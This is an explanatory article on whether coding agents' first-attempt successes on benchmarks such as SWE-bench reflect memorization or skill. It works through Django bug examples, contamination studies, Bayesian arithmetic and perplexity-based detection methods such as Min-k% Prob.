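# Does solving a task on the first attempt show memorization or skill in AI models?

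## What memorization, skill and first-attempt success mean

Developers measure AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers. Large language models learn from text and code, much of it from the public internet, and many benchmark tasks come from the same public sources. A model that answers correctly may therefore have derived the solution from the task, or it may have recalled some or all of it from its training data. Memorization means producing a solution, or its decisive part, by recall. Skill means being able to derive solutions, including for tasks that were not in the training data. The difference matters because people use benchmark scores to predict how a model will do on new work.

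Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which are language models that open files, run commands and edit code in a loop without a person directing each step.

A bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites, shows why a first-attempt success is hard to interpret. Django's username checks accepted names that ended in an invisible line break. Grosse's bug report, *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, explained the cause, named the module that held the two faulty checks and proposed a new search pattern. The developers made a smaller change, keeping the `^` at the start of the pattern and replacing only the `$` at its end with `\Z`. Suppose an agent reads this report, goes straight to the right file, makes that change and passes every test. A competent programmer could do the same from the report alone. But in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures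 frontier coding capabilities* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the fix when the prompt identified the bug only by its task number. Its version of the bug report contained the developers' final pattern instead of the one Grosse had proposed.

### What could explain the quick fix

At least six explanations fit such a run, and more than one can hold at once:

- Verbatim recall: the training data contained the fix and the model reproduces it.
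- Recall of a decisive detail: the model remembers one fact that the task text leaves out. OpenAI gives the case of another Django task, django-14725, whose tests require a parameter named `edit_only`. The task description does not explicitly ask for it. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which Django version had introduced it.
- Familiarity with the project: the model knows how Django arranges its code and has never seen this particular fix.
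- Practice on near-copies: training included tasks very similar to this one.
- Runtime lookup: the agent finds an existing solution during the run, for example online.
- Fresh derivation: the model works out the fix from the report and the code in front of it.

Researchers use "exposure" to mean that a task, its solution or closely related material is in a model's training data. Contamination is exposure to benchmark material that can raise the model's score on that benchmark.

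### How SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified work

The username bug is task django-11099 in SWE-bench. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark from the public history of 12 popular Python projects. They started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes, and kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that edited the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

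For each task, the agent receives the text of the issue and the codebase as it stood before the fix, and must return a patch, which is a list of lines to change. The evaluators apply the patch and run two groups of tests that the agent never sees. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. Tests in the second group pass both before and after the fix, so they catch patches that break something else. The agent solves the task only if every test passes. Its patch does not have to resemble the gold patch, the original human-written change that serves as the reference solution.

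The average codebase in SWE-bench has 438,000 lines, and the average gold patch edits 33. Much of the work is finding the right place to edit, so people suspect memorization when an agent goes straight there.

Many of the original tasks were unfair to the agent, either because the issue was too vague or because the tests rejected valid solutions. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 Python developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on both problems, and OpenAI removed the task if any of them gave it a 2 or 3 on either one. Together with removals for other serious defects, this eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI then built a set of 500 from the remaining tasks, including as many of the longer ones as possible and choosing the rest at random. It warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably seen the material.

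The result is a fairly narrow test. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that nearly half of the tasks come from Django. Reviewers had estimated that 39% of the tasks would take an experienced engineer under 15 minutes, and the gold patches for these change five lines on average. Brand and Denain also note that bug reports often suggest a fix, as Grosse's did, and consider this normal in real reports. A fast, correct answer to such a task is not necessarily remarkable.

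OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, after auditing 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. It found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. Some tests require a name or behavior that the issue never mentions. Success on such a task may be suspect, because the agent had to get the missing information from somewhere else. OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, and later reported that frontier models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It is also unclear how much of that rise reflects skill rather than memorization.

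### One success and an average success rate

First-attempt success means solving a task in a single run. An agent may search the code, write a patch, see its own test fail and revise the patch before submitting, and all of this counts as one attempt.

As a score, first-attempt success goes by the name pass@1: the share of tasks that the agent solves in one run each. The usual way of estimating it comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Run each of N tasks m times, and let c be the number of successful runs on a given task. The estimated probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

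pass@k = average over the N tasks of 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of m. For k = 1 each term reduces to c/m, the plain success rate on that task.

Most papers run each task only once, according to Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. To measure how this affects scores, they collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, with ten runs per task under each of twelve set-ups. Within a single set-up, the benchmark score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used. The runs still differed when they turned off the deliberate randomness in the model's word choice.

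Results on individual tasks vary far more between runs than the total score does. One of the agents, DeepSWE-preview, had a pass@1 of 34.4%. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once, but only 15.5% all five times. Much of its first-attempt score therefore came from tasks that it sometimes fails. One success on a task shows only that the agent's success rate on it is above zero. If an agent solves a task in half of its runs, the task would count as solved on the first attempt in half of all single-run evaluations.

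### A formal definition of memorization

A model can produce a text without having memorized it. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a training text that contains a request for 2 to the power of 100 and the 31-digit answer. A model that later outputs the number may have memorized it or calculated it. The paper proposes a definition of memorization that separates what a model retains about a particular text from generalization, which is what it has learned about the process that produces such texts.

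The definition counts bits. A model that gives a text the probability p can encode it in −log₂ p bits, so a text that the model predicts well has a short code. Morris and colleagues compare the model under study, the target, with a reference model that represents general knowledge of this kind of data. The "unintended memorization" of a text x is the number of bits that the target saves beyond what the reference already provides:

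mem(x) = H(x | reference) − H(x | reference and target)

Here H is the length of the shortest code for x. In practice, the first term is estimated from the reference model's probability for x, and the second from the higher of the reference and target models' probabilities. Suppose the reference gives a patch a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰ and the target gives it 2⁻¹⁰. The target has then memorized 50 bits of the patch. If the reference also gives it 2⁻¹⁰, the target has memorized zero bits, even if it writes the patch out fluently.

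Their experiments show why the comparison is necessary. Models trained on large collections of text without duplicates could complete passages from the training data about as often as passages they had never seen, so generalization accounted for all the apparent recall. In some cases, by contrast, a statistical test could tell quite reliably which passages had been in the training data (a score of 0.97 out of 1), although the model could not reproduce any of them. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and were much smaller than those behind leading coding agents.

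The definition doesn't fully settle what counts as memorization for agents. It applies to one particular text, while a SWE-bench task accepts any patch that passes the tests, and an agent reaches its patch through a series of actions and observations. The answer also depends on the reference model. Django's conventions count as general knowledge if the reference model was trained on the project's code, and as memorized if it wasn't. Finally, a figure in bits measures how much the model has stored, so it doesn't show whether the model used that information in a given run.

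### Why memory and skill overlap

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization or Memorization*, frame the usual question as a choice between the model understanding the task and merely having seen the test data. Human programmers do not fit this choice very well. A developer who has worked on Django for years opens the right file at once because they remember the project, and nobody would call that cheating.

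*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the evaluation organization METR, compares how long maintainers and outside contractors took to fix recent issues in one of METR's own code repositories. On one issue, a missing folder that made a plotting step crash, a maintainer needed 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The maintainers were roughly 5 to 18 times faster on the four issues with both timings, though four is too few for a precise ratio. These were new problems with no existing fix to remember, so people who know a project can solve problems in it very quickly without having seen the answer.

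A single patch can also involve both recall and reasoning. In the `edit_only` case, the model recalled the parameter's name but still had to write the code that made it work. Recall can also be imperfect. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2, given a fragment of the description of django-11451, produced the exact gold patch for a bug in Django's login code. The model did write the same condition, but put it a few lines too early, before the code that looks for the username in a second place, so a login that supplied the username there would fail. To get a working fix, an agent would have to read the surrounding code and move the lines.

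### Exposure, use and the clean success rate

Asking whether a model "memorized" a task combines three questions that need different evidence: whether the model had seen the task before, whether it used what it had seen, and whether it would have succeeded without having seen it.

Exposure is sometimes easy to establish. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered one problem from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, then continued with the next four in order, including their reference solutions and a spelling mistake from the original. Over many prompts, it reproduced 96.3% of the benchmark this way, compared with 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the gold patch or exact wording of at least some SWE-bench Verified tasks. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) lists django-11099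 and django-11451 as suspected cases of contamination.

A model may see answers in training without using them later. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, trained BERT, an early language model, on text that included test questions with their answers. They then measured how much better it did on those questions than on unseen ones, first when it simply had to fill in the answer and later when it performed the actual task. In one experiment the advantage was 15% when filling in the answer but under 1% on the task, so the model had stored answers that it did not exploit. When the test questions came early in training, the benefit on the task was larger than the recall they could detect. A model can therefore do badly when asked to recall a task and still benefit from having seen it. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) also distinguishes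 between storing answers and exploiting them. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), the effect of planted benchmark answers grew with the number of repetitions and shrank as training continued on other data.

Whether the model would have succeeded anyway depends on its clean success rate, the probability that it would solve the task in one attempt if it had never been exposed to it. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) uses this kind of comparison to measure memorization. An example's counterfactual memorization is how much better, on average, models trained with the example perform on it than models trained without it. The researchers trained 400 small models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents. Easy texts tended to score low, because models predicted them well either way. Texts with many near-duplicates also scored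 low, because removing one copy left the others in place. The same fix can appear many times in public code, so estimating a clean success rate would require removing every copy from the training data.

Nobody can retrain a frontier model hundreds of times for this purpose, but smaller experiments can control exposure directly. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 new coding tasks, each with four possible answers and no way to work out the right one. For each model and type of task, Singh trained two add-on modules, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, so that every task had one exposed and one unexposed version of the same model. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points from about 25%, the rate expected from guessing. Even after repeated training on the answers, the exposed versions got most of the tasks wrong. The size of the effect is specific to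 this set-up, because the success rate without exposure is fixed at chance on Singh's tasks but can be anywhere between 0 and 1 on a real bug.

Treating exposure as proof of memorization can make a score too low. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also gives an adjusted score that marks every leaked example as wrong, which lowers ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's HumanEval score from 100 to 3.66. This adjustment removes all credit that recall might explain, but the result is not an estimate of the clean success rate, since a capable model would surely solve more than 4% of such short exercises without having seen them.

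The two Django tasks differ in the same way. A model may have seen the fix for the username bug, and may even have recalled it, but its clean success rate is probably still high because Grosse's report names the module and nearly spells out the new pattern. On django-14725, the clean success rate is probably close to zero, because a model without outside knowledge would have to guess that the tests expect a parameter called `edit_only`.

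## How much a first-attempt success can prove

Suppose an agent solves both the username bug and the `edit_only` task on its first attempt. The `edit_only` success looks like stronger evidence of memorization, because the clean success rate on that task is probably much lower. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how large the difference can be.

### The arithmetic of one success

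For this calculation, a solution counts as memorized if the model has stored it, or its decisive part, from its training data. Let P(M) be the probability an evaluator gives this before the run, known as the prior. Let r be the chance that the agent solves the task in one attempt if it has memorized the solution, and p the chance if it hasn't. In practice p is the clean success rate, though it can be slightly higher if the model has seen related material without storing the solution. After a success S, Bayes' rule gives

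P(M | S) = r · P(M) / [r · P(M) + p · P(not M)]

The expression for P(not M | S) has the same denominator, so dividing one by the other leaves

P(M | S) / P(not M | S) = [P(M) / P(not M)] × (r / p)

The odds of memorization are the probability that the model memorized the task divided by the probability that it didn't. One success multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio r/p, where r is the probability of success if the model memorized the task and p is the probability of success if it didn't.

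This example uses a 20% prior probability of memorization, which is odds of 0.25, and r = 0.95. If p is 0.9, the ratio r/p is 1.06, and one success raises the odds to 0.264, a probability of about 21%. If p is 0.02, the ratio is 47.5, and one success raises the odds to 11.9, or about 92%. The table gives the probability of memorization after one success for three priors, all with r = 0.95.

| Clean success rate p | Ratio r/p | Prior 5% | Prior 20% | Prior 50% |
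|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.06 | 5% | 21% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 9% | 32% | 66% |
| 0.2 | 4.75 | 20% | 54% | 83% |
| 0.02 | 47.5 | 71% | 92% | 98% |

Since r cannot exceed 1, a success multiplies the odds of memorization by at most 1/p. If the model would solve the task half the time without having memorized it, a success can at most double those odds. For an evaluator who starts with a 20% probability of memorization, a success makes memorization more likely than not only if p is below about 0.24.

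A failure multiplies the odds by (1 − r)/(1 − p). With p at 0.9, a failure halves the odds, lowering the probability from 20% to 11%. On an easy task, a failure is therefore more informative than a success.

The likelihood that a model memorized a solution doesn't determine how much memorization inflates its score. Suppose a model is known to have memorized a solution and has a 95% chance of solving the task on the first attempt. Memorization adds only five percentage points if the model would otherwise have had a 90% chance, but 93 points if it would have had a 2% chance.

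### The clean success rate depends on the model and the task

As models improve, p rises and the same success becomes weaker evidence of memorization. The testing company Vals AI ran dozens of models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using the same minimal agent program with only a command line (*SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). GPT-5 solved 69.0% of the tasks, GPT-5.2 75.8% and Claude Opus 5 97.0%. On the 42 tasks that reviewers had expected to take an engineer one to four hours, GPT-5 solved 26% and Claude Opus 5 solved 90%. If memorization had not contributed to these rates, a success on such a task would raise a 20% prior probability of memorization to about 48% for GPT-5, but only to 21% for Claude Opus 5.

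They are not clean success rates, however, because they already include whatever the models had memorized. If a model has memorized a share m of the tasks, its expected score is

score = m · r + (1 − m) · p

with r and p averaged over the tasks concerned. Even with r fixed at 1, this is one equation with two unknowns. A score of 97% fits a model that memorized 20% of the tasks and solves 96% of the others, and it also fits one that memorized 90% and solves 70% of the others. An evaluator therefore has to get p from somewhere else, for example from changed or newly written tasks.

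The value of p also has to suit the task. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed faulty tasks from SWE-bench Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 99.1% of the tasks that were kept. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), where an agent keeps building on its own code and must pass every step, the same model succeeded in only 17.8% of runs. With p at 17.8%, one success would raise a 20% prior probability of memorization to about 57%. A success on the repaired SWE-bench Pro tasks would be practically no evidence of memorization. These averages may not hold for a particular task, since each benchmark mixes easier and harder ones.

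### Repeated successes

Each further success on the same task multiplies the odds of memorization by r/p only if a model without the memorized solution has an independent chance p of succeeding on each run. Under that assumption, with p at 0.5 and r at 0.95, five successes would multiply the odds by about 25 and raise a 20% prior to 86%. But an evaluator may have set p at 0.5 because the model reliably solves half the tasks of this kind and never solves the rest. In that case, the first success shows that the model can do this task, and the next four would be expected with or without memorization.

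Let q be the model's true clean success rate on this task. The chance of n successes without memorization is the average of qⁿ over the plausible values of q. Because the evaluator doesn't know q exactly, this average is larger than pⁿ for two or more runs.

Measured results are much closer to the all-or-nothing pattern than to independent coin flips. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), a benchmark for programming the rules of video games, Qwen-3.8-Max solved 45.4% of tasks per attempt and 27.8% in all three attempts. If every task had the same chance of being solved and the attempts were independent, it would have solved only about 9% in all three. *Continue or Restart* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 147,002 coding-agent runs and used the intraclass correlation to measure how similar the outcomes were for runs on the same task. This correlation is 0 if knowing the task does not help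 predict the outcome and 1 if all runs on a task have the same result. It was between 0.71 and 0.82 for the four combinations of model and agent program studied.

If a model that hasn't memorized the solution succeeds with probability p in each run, and the results of two runs have correlation ρ, both runs succeed with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). For p = 0.5 and ρ = 0.8, that is 0.45, compared with 0.25 for independent runs. If a model that has memorized the solution succeeds 95% of the time in each run, independently, one success multiplies the odds of memorization by 1.9, and two multiply them by only 2.0 in total. A 20% prior probability of memorization rises to 32% after the first success and 33% after the second. If runs were also independent for a model that hasn't memorized the solution, it would reach 47% after the second.

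This may understate what repetition adds. The correlations come from ordinary runs, and memorization can produce tasks that a model solves every time. Runs without memorization could therefore be less correlated. Still, an evaluator who sees a model succeed repeatedly should raise the estimate of p as well as the probability of memorization. On *Multi-step SWE*, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 24.6% of the tasks at least once in four runs. If it had an independent 17.8% chance of solving each task in each run, it would solve about 54% at least once. Its successes were concentrated on a small group of tasks, where its success rate was far above the average.

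### Recall can fail

A stored solution does not guarantee success. Let a be the chance that recall delivers what the agent needs. If recall fails, the agent can still try to derive the solution, so

r = a + (1 − a) · p

provided that a faulty memory doesn't lead the agent astray. On hard tasks, the evidence depends heavily on a. With p at 0.02 and reliable recall, one success took the 20% prior to 92%. If recall works only one time in ten, r falls to about 0.12 and the same success takes it to 60%.

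Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured how easily recall fails. They trained small models (34 to 344 million parameters) on text containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the test problems and solutions from MATH, a set of competition problems. Models that saw ten copies or fewer scored about as badly as those that saw none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. The benefit of seeing the test problems also depended on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut the heavily contaminated models' scores by a factor of up to 40.

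Long solutions were harder to reproduce than short ones. With 316 copies, the same change in temperature made the largest model lose about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and nearly all of it at 400 tokens. A one-character change to a search pattern should therefore be much easier to recall than a patch that spans several files.

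These models could almost never solve the problems any other way, so one mistake in the recited text usually made the attempt fail. A coding agent may need to remember only a name, and can work out and test the rest. So r could be much higher for agents than these experiments suggest, but we can't assume it is 1.

### Tasks that should be almost impossible

Success is most revealing where p is close to zero, as it can be on faulty benchmark tasks. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced implementation details that a correct solution need not share. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functions that the description left out. A further 5.1% had miscellaneous faults, which brings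 the total of faulty tasks to 59.4%, or about 82.

One task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, asks for type hints to appear in diagrams. The original fix happened to introduce a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name, so a working solution with a differently named function fails before any test runs. In a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the original change fixed three reported problems with one function, but the agent sees the description of only one. OpenAI's models often fixed that problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

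GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Luck is a poor explanation, because if p were 0.02 on all 82 flawed tasks, one attempt at each would produce fewer than two successes on average. Either GPT-5.2 had information from outside the task or p was much higher than the reviewers thought. OpenAI does not report how many attempts these successes took.

Even a modest chance that the reviewers were wrong weakens the evidence from a success. Suppose an evaluator is 90% confident that p is 0.02 on a task, but allows a 10% chance that a strong model would solve it 60% of the time. The average p is then 0.078, and one success raises a 20% prior to 75% instead of 92%.

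A test can be too strict without making success unlikely. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026) describes an audit of 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a training collection similar to SWE-bench. To call a test too strict, the auditing agents had to write a valid fix and show that the test rejected it. They judged the tests too strict in 1,091 tasks. But one rejected fix proves only that at least one correct solution fails, and an agent may usually write one that passes.

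The missing detail may also be in the codebase. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, agents inspected each suspect task's code to separate real gaps from ambiguity that nearby code and project conventions could resolve. The agents and a researcher marked 200 of the 731 tasks as broken, while human engineers marked 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. How impossible a task looks evidently depends on who examines it and what access they have to the code.

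Claude Opus 5 later scored 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified, failing 15 tasks. Even if all 15 were among the 82 tasks OpenAI judged flawed, the model passed the other 67. It could have memorized many of the solutions, found answers during the run, or inferred unstated requirements that o3 could not.

SWE-bench Pro offers evidence in the other direction. One of its tasks, from the security scanner Vuls, has a hidden test that expects an application to be listed as `Sample`, while the instructions led agents to report `Sample.app`. According to Dan and colleagues, none of the earlier agent set-ups passed. Once the instructions said to drop the ending, all five systems in the comparison passed. The 27 tasks with repaired instructions include 18 that every earlier set-up had failed, and all the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18. The original fixes were public before the models were built,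 so the models could have been exposed to them. Yet before the repairs, the models neither recalled nor guessed what those 18 tasks required.

OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited, but it had selected tasks that were difficult for o3, so that figure is not the error rate of the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are about 16% of the full 500, and the 362 tasks it did not audit may have more. Brand and Denain, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, had called the benchmark's error rate relatively low.

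### What GPT-5.2 knew about `edit_only`

OpenAI's main example from the 31 is django-14725, the `edit_only` task. It concerns formsets, which let a web page show several forms at once, for instance to edit a list of database records. Developers wanted to let users change existing records without creating new ones.

A model could guess the parameter name `edit_only` without having seen the fix, because the original request contains nearly the same phrase. In *Provide a way for model formsets to disallow new object creation*, Graham complained that Django had no way to create an "edit only" view.

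Django's own contributors proposed three different names, which shows how uncertain a guess would be. Rav (2016) proposed `can_create` in a mailing-list post about the same request. Three years later Parth Patil chose `edit_only`, and the developer who wrote the final patch built on his version. After its release, another developer suggested `can_add`, because Django already used names beginning with `can_`. A model that followed the project's conventions would therefore probably have picked the wrong name, while one that followed the wording of the request could have picked the right one. If a third of clean attempts succeeded, a success would raise a 20% prior probability of memorization to only about 42%. Three human choices are far too few to establish that rate, but they make a p of 0.02 hard to defend.

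GPT-5.2's written reasoning is better evidence of prior knowledge than its success is. The model wrote, "There is also `edit_only` parameter maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", then considered that the code it was given might predate the parameter. A model inventing a name would have no reason to assign it to a future version of Django. OpenAI points out that 4.1 is correct and concludes that GPT-5.2 knew the release notes. The model clearly knew about the parameter from outside the task.

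The model could have learned this in many places. Paroz reported a bug in the new feature and discussed the parameter by name in *New FormSet.edit_only only set when formset created by modelformset_factory*. Django 4.1 and every copy of it contain the finished code. Removing SWE-bench's files from the training data would not remove any of these sources.

Knowing that a parameter exists is different from recalling the patch that introduced it, though in this case little code remained to be written. Patil had published the patch's central lines in *GSoC Task 6* (parthvpatil, 2019). They save changes to existing records and skip saving new ones if `edit_only` is on. GPT-5.2 could have recalled those lines or worked them out, and the quoted reasoning is consistent with both. OpenAI got models to reproduce gold patches for other tasks by asking for them directly, but that does not show how GPT-5.2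 solved this one.

The example therefore supports the conclusion that GPT-5.2 used a decisive detail it had learned in training, but it doesn't establish that the other 30 successes had the same cause.

Comparing a model with its predecessor gives some idea of how often lucky guesses occur. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites an audit of Kimi K3.1, a Chinese model, on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. In the audit, 23.3% of Kimi K3.1's attempts contained rules that appeared only in the hidden tests, while none of the attempts by its predecessor, Kimi K3, did. In a replication on 63 tasks, an automatic judge found hidden rules that were absent from both the instructions and anything the agent had read during the run on nine tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro and one for Kimi K3. If the older model's rate is a fair estimate of guessing, about eight of Kimi K3.1 Pro's nine cases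 need another explanation. The estimate is rough because the counts are small and a more capable model may also be better at guessing what a test will check.

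## Low perplexity and repeated identical outputs

A language model assigns a probability to every token it reads or writes, so an evaluator with access to those probabilities can check how well the model predicts the gold patch. An evaluator without access can give the model the same prompt many times and compare the answers. Researchers treat a very predictable solution, or a series of near-identical answers, as a sign of memorization, but both also occur when a task has one obvious answer.

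### Perplexity and Min-k% Prob

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. For a text x of N tokens,

perplexity(x) = exp[ −(1/N) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) ]

where p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) is the probability the model gives to token t after reading the tokens before it. A perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of every token. A perplexity of 10 means that it was as unsure, on average, as if it had to pick from ten equally likely tokens.

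Suppose a line of code has four tokens, with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9. Their product is 0.324, and the perplexity is 0.324 to the power of −1/4, or about 1.33. If the third token were an unexpected name with a probability of 0.01, the perplexity would be about 3.5.

An evaluator can measure perplexity on either the task text or the solution that follows it. Low perplexity on the task text suggests that the model has seen the benchmark. Low perplexity on the solution is more relevant to memorization, but it also depends on how predictable the task makes the solution.

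Averaging over all tokens can hide a few surprising ones. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, therefore proposed Min-k% Prob, which looks only at the least likely tokens. They reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few words the model did not expect, while a text from the training data contains fewer. The score is

Min-k%(x) = (1/|E|) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎), summed over the tokens in E

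where E is the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. A higher score, closer to zero, suggests exposure. Take a ten-token text in which eight tokens have a probability of 0.9 and two have 0.01, and another in which every token has a probability of 0.366. Both have a perplexity of 2.73. With k at 20, the first text scores −4.6 and the second −1.0, so only the second looks familiar.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on 394 Wikipedia articles about events after the start of 2023, which the models could not have seen, and 394 older articles, which the models had probably seen. They scored each detector by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random seen text above a random unseen one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Across five models, Min-k% Prob averaged 0.72 and plain perplexity averaged 0.67.

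An AUC of 0.72 is fairly weak evidence about a single text. If the scores of seen and unseen texts follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold halfway between them flags about 66% of the seen texts and 34% of the unseen ones. A flag then roughly doubles the odds that the model saw the text, which raises a prior probability of 20% to about 33%.

Longer texts were easier to classify. On 512-word passages from books, Min-k% Prob reached an AUC of 0.88 for GPT-3. Many bug fixes are far shorter than the study's shortest Wikipedia excerpts, which had 32 words. With k set to 20, the score of a five-token change depends on only one token.

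The Wikipedia test may also have been too easy, because the seen and unseen articles describe events from different years. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, reviewed 50 papers on detection and tested three common assumptions. The detectors did no better than guessing on data that developers had used for pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The review also cites two studies that drew seen and unseen texts from different parts of one training collection and got near-random results from both perplexity and Min-k% Prob. Another study in the review found that neither kind of score worked for code generation.

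### Why an unseen solution can be predictable

A model can give a high probability to a solution it has never seen for at least three reasons. The solution may be short, so there are few tokens to get wrong. It may be conventional, like the standard way to open a file in Python. Or the task may rule out other solutions. All three apply to the username bug in Django. The bug report contains hints, and the agent can see the faulty line. Almost every token of the corrected line is copied from it.

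Using perplexity to detect training data can produce errors in both directions. *Fine-tuning can Help Detect Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2024) notes that unseen text can have low perplexity if it is repetitive or uses frequent words, and that text from the training data can have high perplexity if it contains rare tokens. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the Min-k% Prob method also tends to label unseen text made of common words as training data.

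The Bayes calculation for first-attempt success also applies to low perplexity. If 90% of memorized fixes and 60% of unmemorized ones fall below a perplexity threshold, a score below it multiplies the odds of memorization by 1.5, which raises a 20% prior to 27%. On hard tasks with unusual solutions, fewer unmemorized fixes would score this low, so a low score would be stronger evidence of memorization.

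Perplexity averages over all the tokens in an output, so it can hide the one that matters. Suppose a patch has 200 tokens, one of which is a parameter name that the task leaves out, and two models give every other token a probability of 0.9. If the first model has no outside knowledge and gives the name a probability of 0.01, its perplexity on the patch is 1.14. If the second remembers the name and gives it 0.9 as well, its perplexity is 1.11. The difference is small, even though the tests pass only with the right name. For a task like `edit_only`, an evaluator would learn more from the probability of the name alone.

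### Comparing with a reference model

Morris and colleagues' definition of memorization suggests a correction, which is to subtract what a reference model already predicts. Shi and colleagues describe the usual version, in which the reference model has the same design as the model under test but is trained on other data of the same kind. The reference model's score then measures how difficult the text is in general.

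For a frontier model, this would mean training a second frontier model on data that outsiders do not have, so researchers use cheaper references. Shi and colleagues tried smaller models from the same family, for example LLaMA 7B as the reference for LLaMA 65B. This gave an average AUC of 0.66, no better than perplexity alone. The small models had learned from the same data, so subtracting their scores may have removed some of the memorization along with the text's general difficulty.

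A weaker reference model causes the opposite error, making skill look like memorization. Suppose the reference needs 60 bits to encode a patch, the model under test needs 10, and an equally capable model that had never seen the patch would need 15. Then 45 bits of the 50-bit difference between the reference and the tested model reflect skill. This error is hard to avoid for old Django bugs, because a model that predates the fix is also much weaker than current ones.

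Another correction compares each token with the alternatives the model considered at that point. Min-K%++, which Zhang et al. (2025), in *Min-K%++*, introduced, replaces the log-probability of a token with

zₜ = (log p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) − μₜ) / σₜ

where μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over all possible next tokens, weighted by how likely the model considers them. It then averages the lowest k% of these values. If a token has a probability of 0.9 and one rival has the remaining 0.1, z is 0.33. If a token has a probability of 0.3 and seventy rivals have 0.01 each, z is 1.53. The method gives little credit for a token that the context nearly forces, and more for one that stands out from many possible alternatives.

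On the Wikipedia test, Min-K%++ beat the next-best method by 6.2% to 10.5%, and on a harder test it matched a method that uses a reference model. *Gap-K%* (2026) still lists Min-K%++ and Min-k% Prob among the state-of-the-art methods. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) describes Min-K%++ as a response to problems with the original method, which depends on text length and gives unstable scores on short texts. But Min-K%++ needs the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which the developers of closed models do not provide. A capable model can also give the right token a much higher probability than the alternatives by analyzing the bug, and the formula cannot distinguish that from recall.

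### Comparing bug fixes with new code

Evaluators can also keep the same model and compare the benchmark with similar material the model has not seen. *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (Ramos, Canelas et al., 2024) did this for five collections of real bugs. It compared the fixed versions of the affected files with 250 Java and 250 Python files from projects published in 2024, after filtering out projects that overlapped with older code. For each file, it computed the average negative log-likelihood per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity.

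The table gives results for three of the nine models. Defects4J is a Java benchmark first released in 2014, and SWE-bench Lite is a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, which uses Python. Lower values mean more predictable code. Only values in the same row are comparable, because models divide text into tokens differently.

| Model | Defects4J | New Java code | SWE-bench Lite | New Python code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
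| CodeGen-Multi 6B | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 1.03 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

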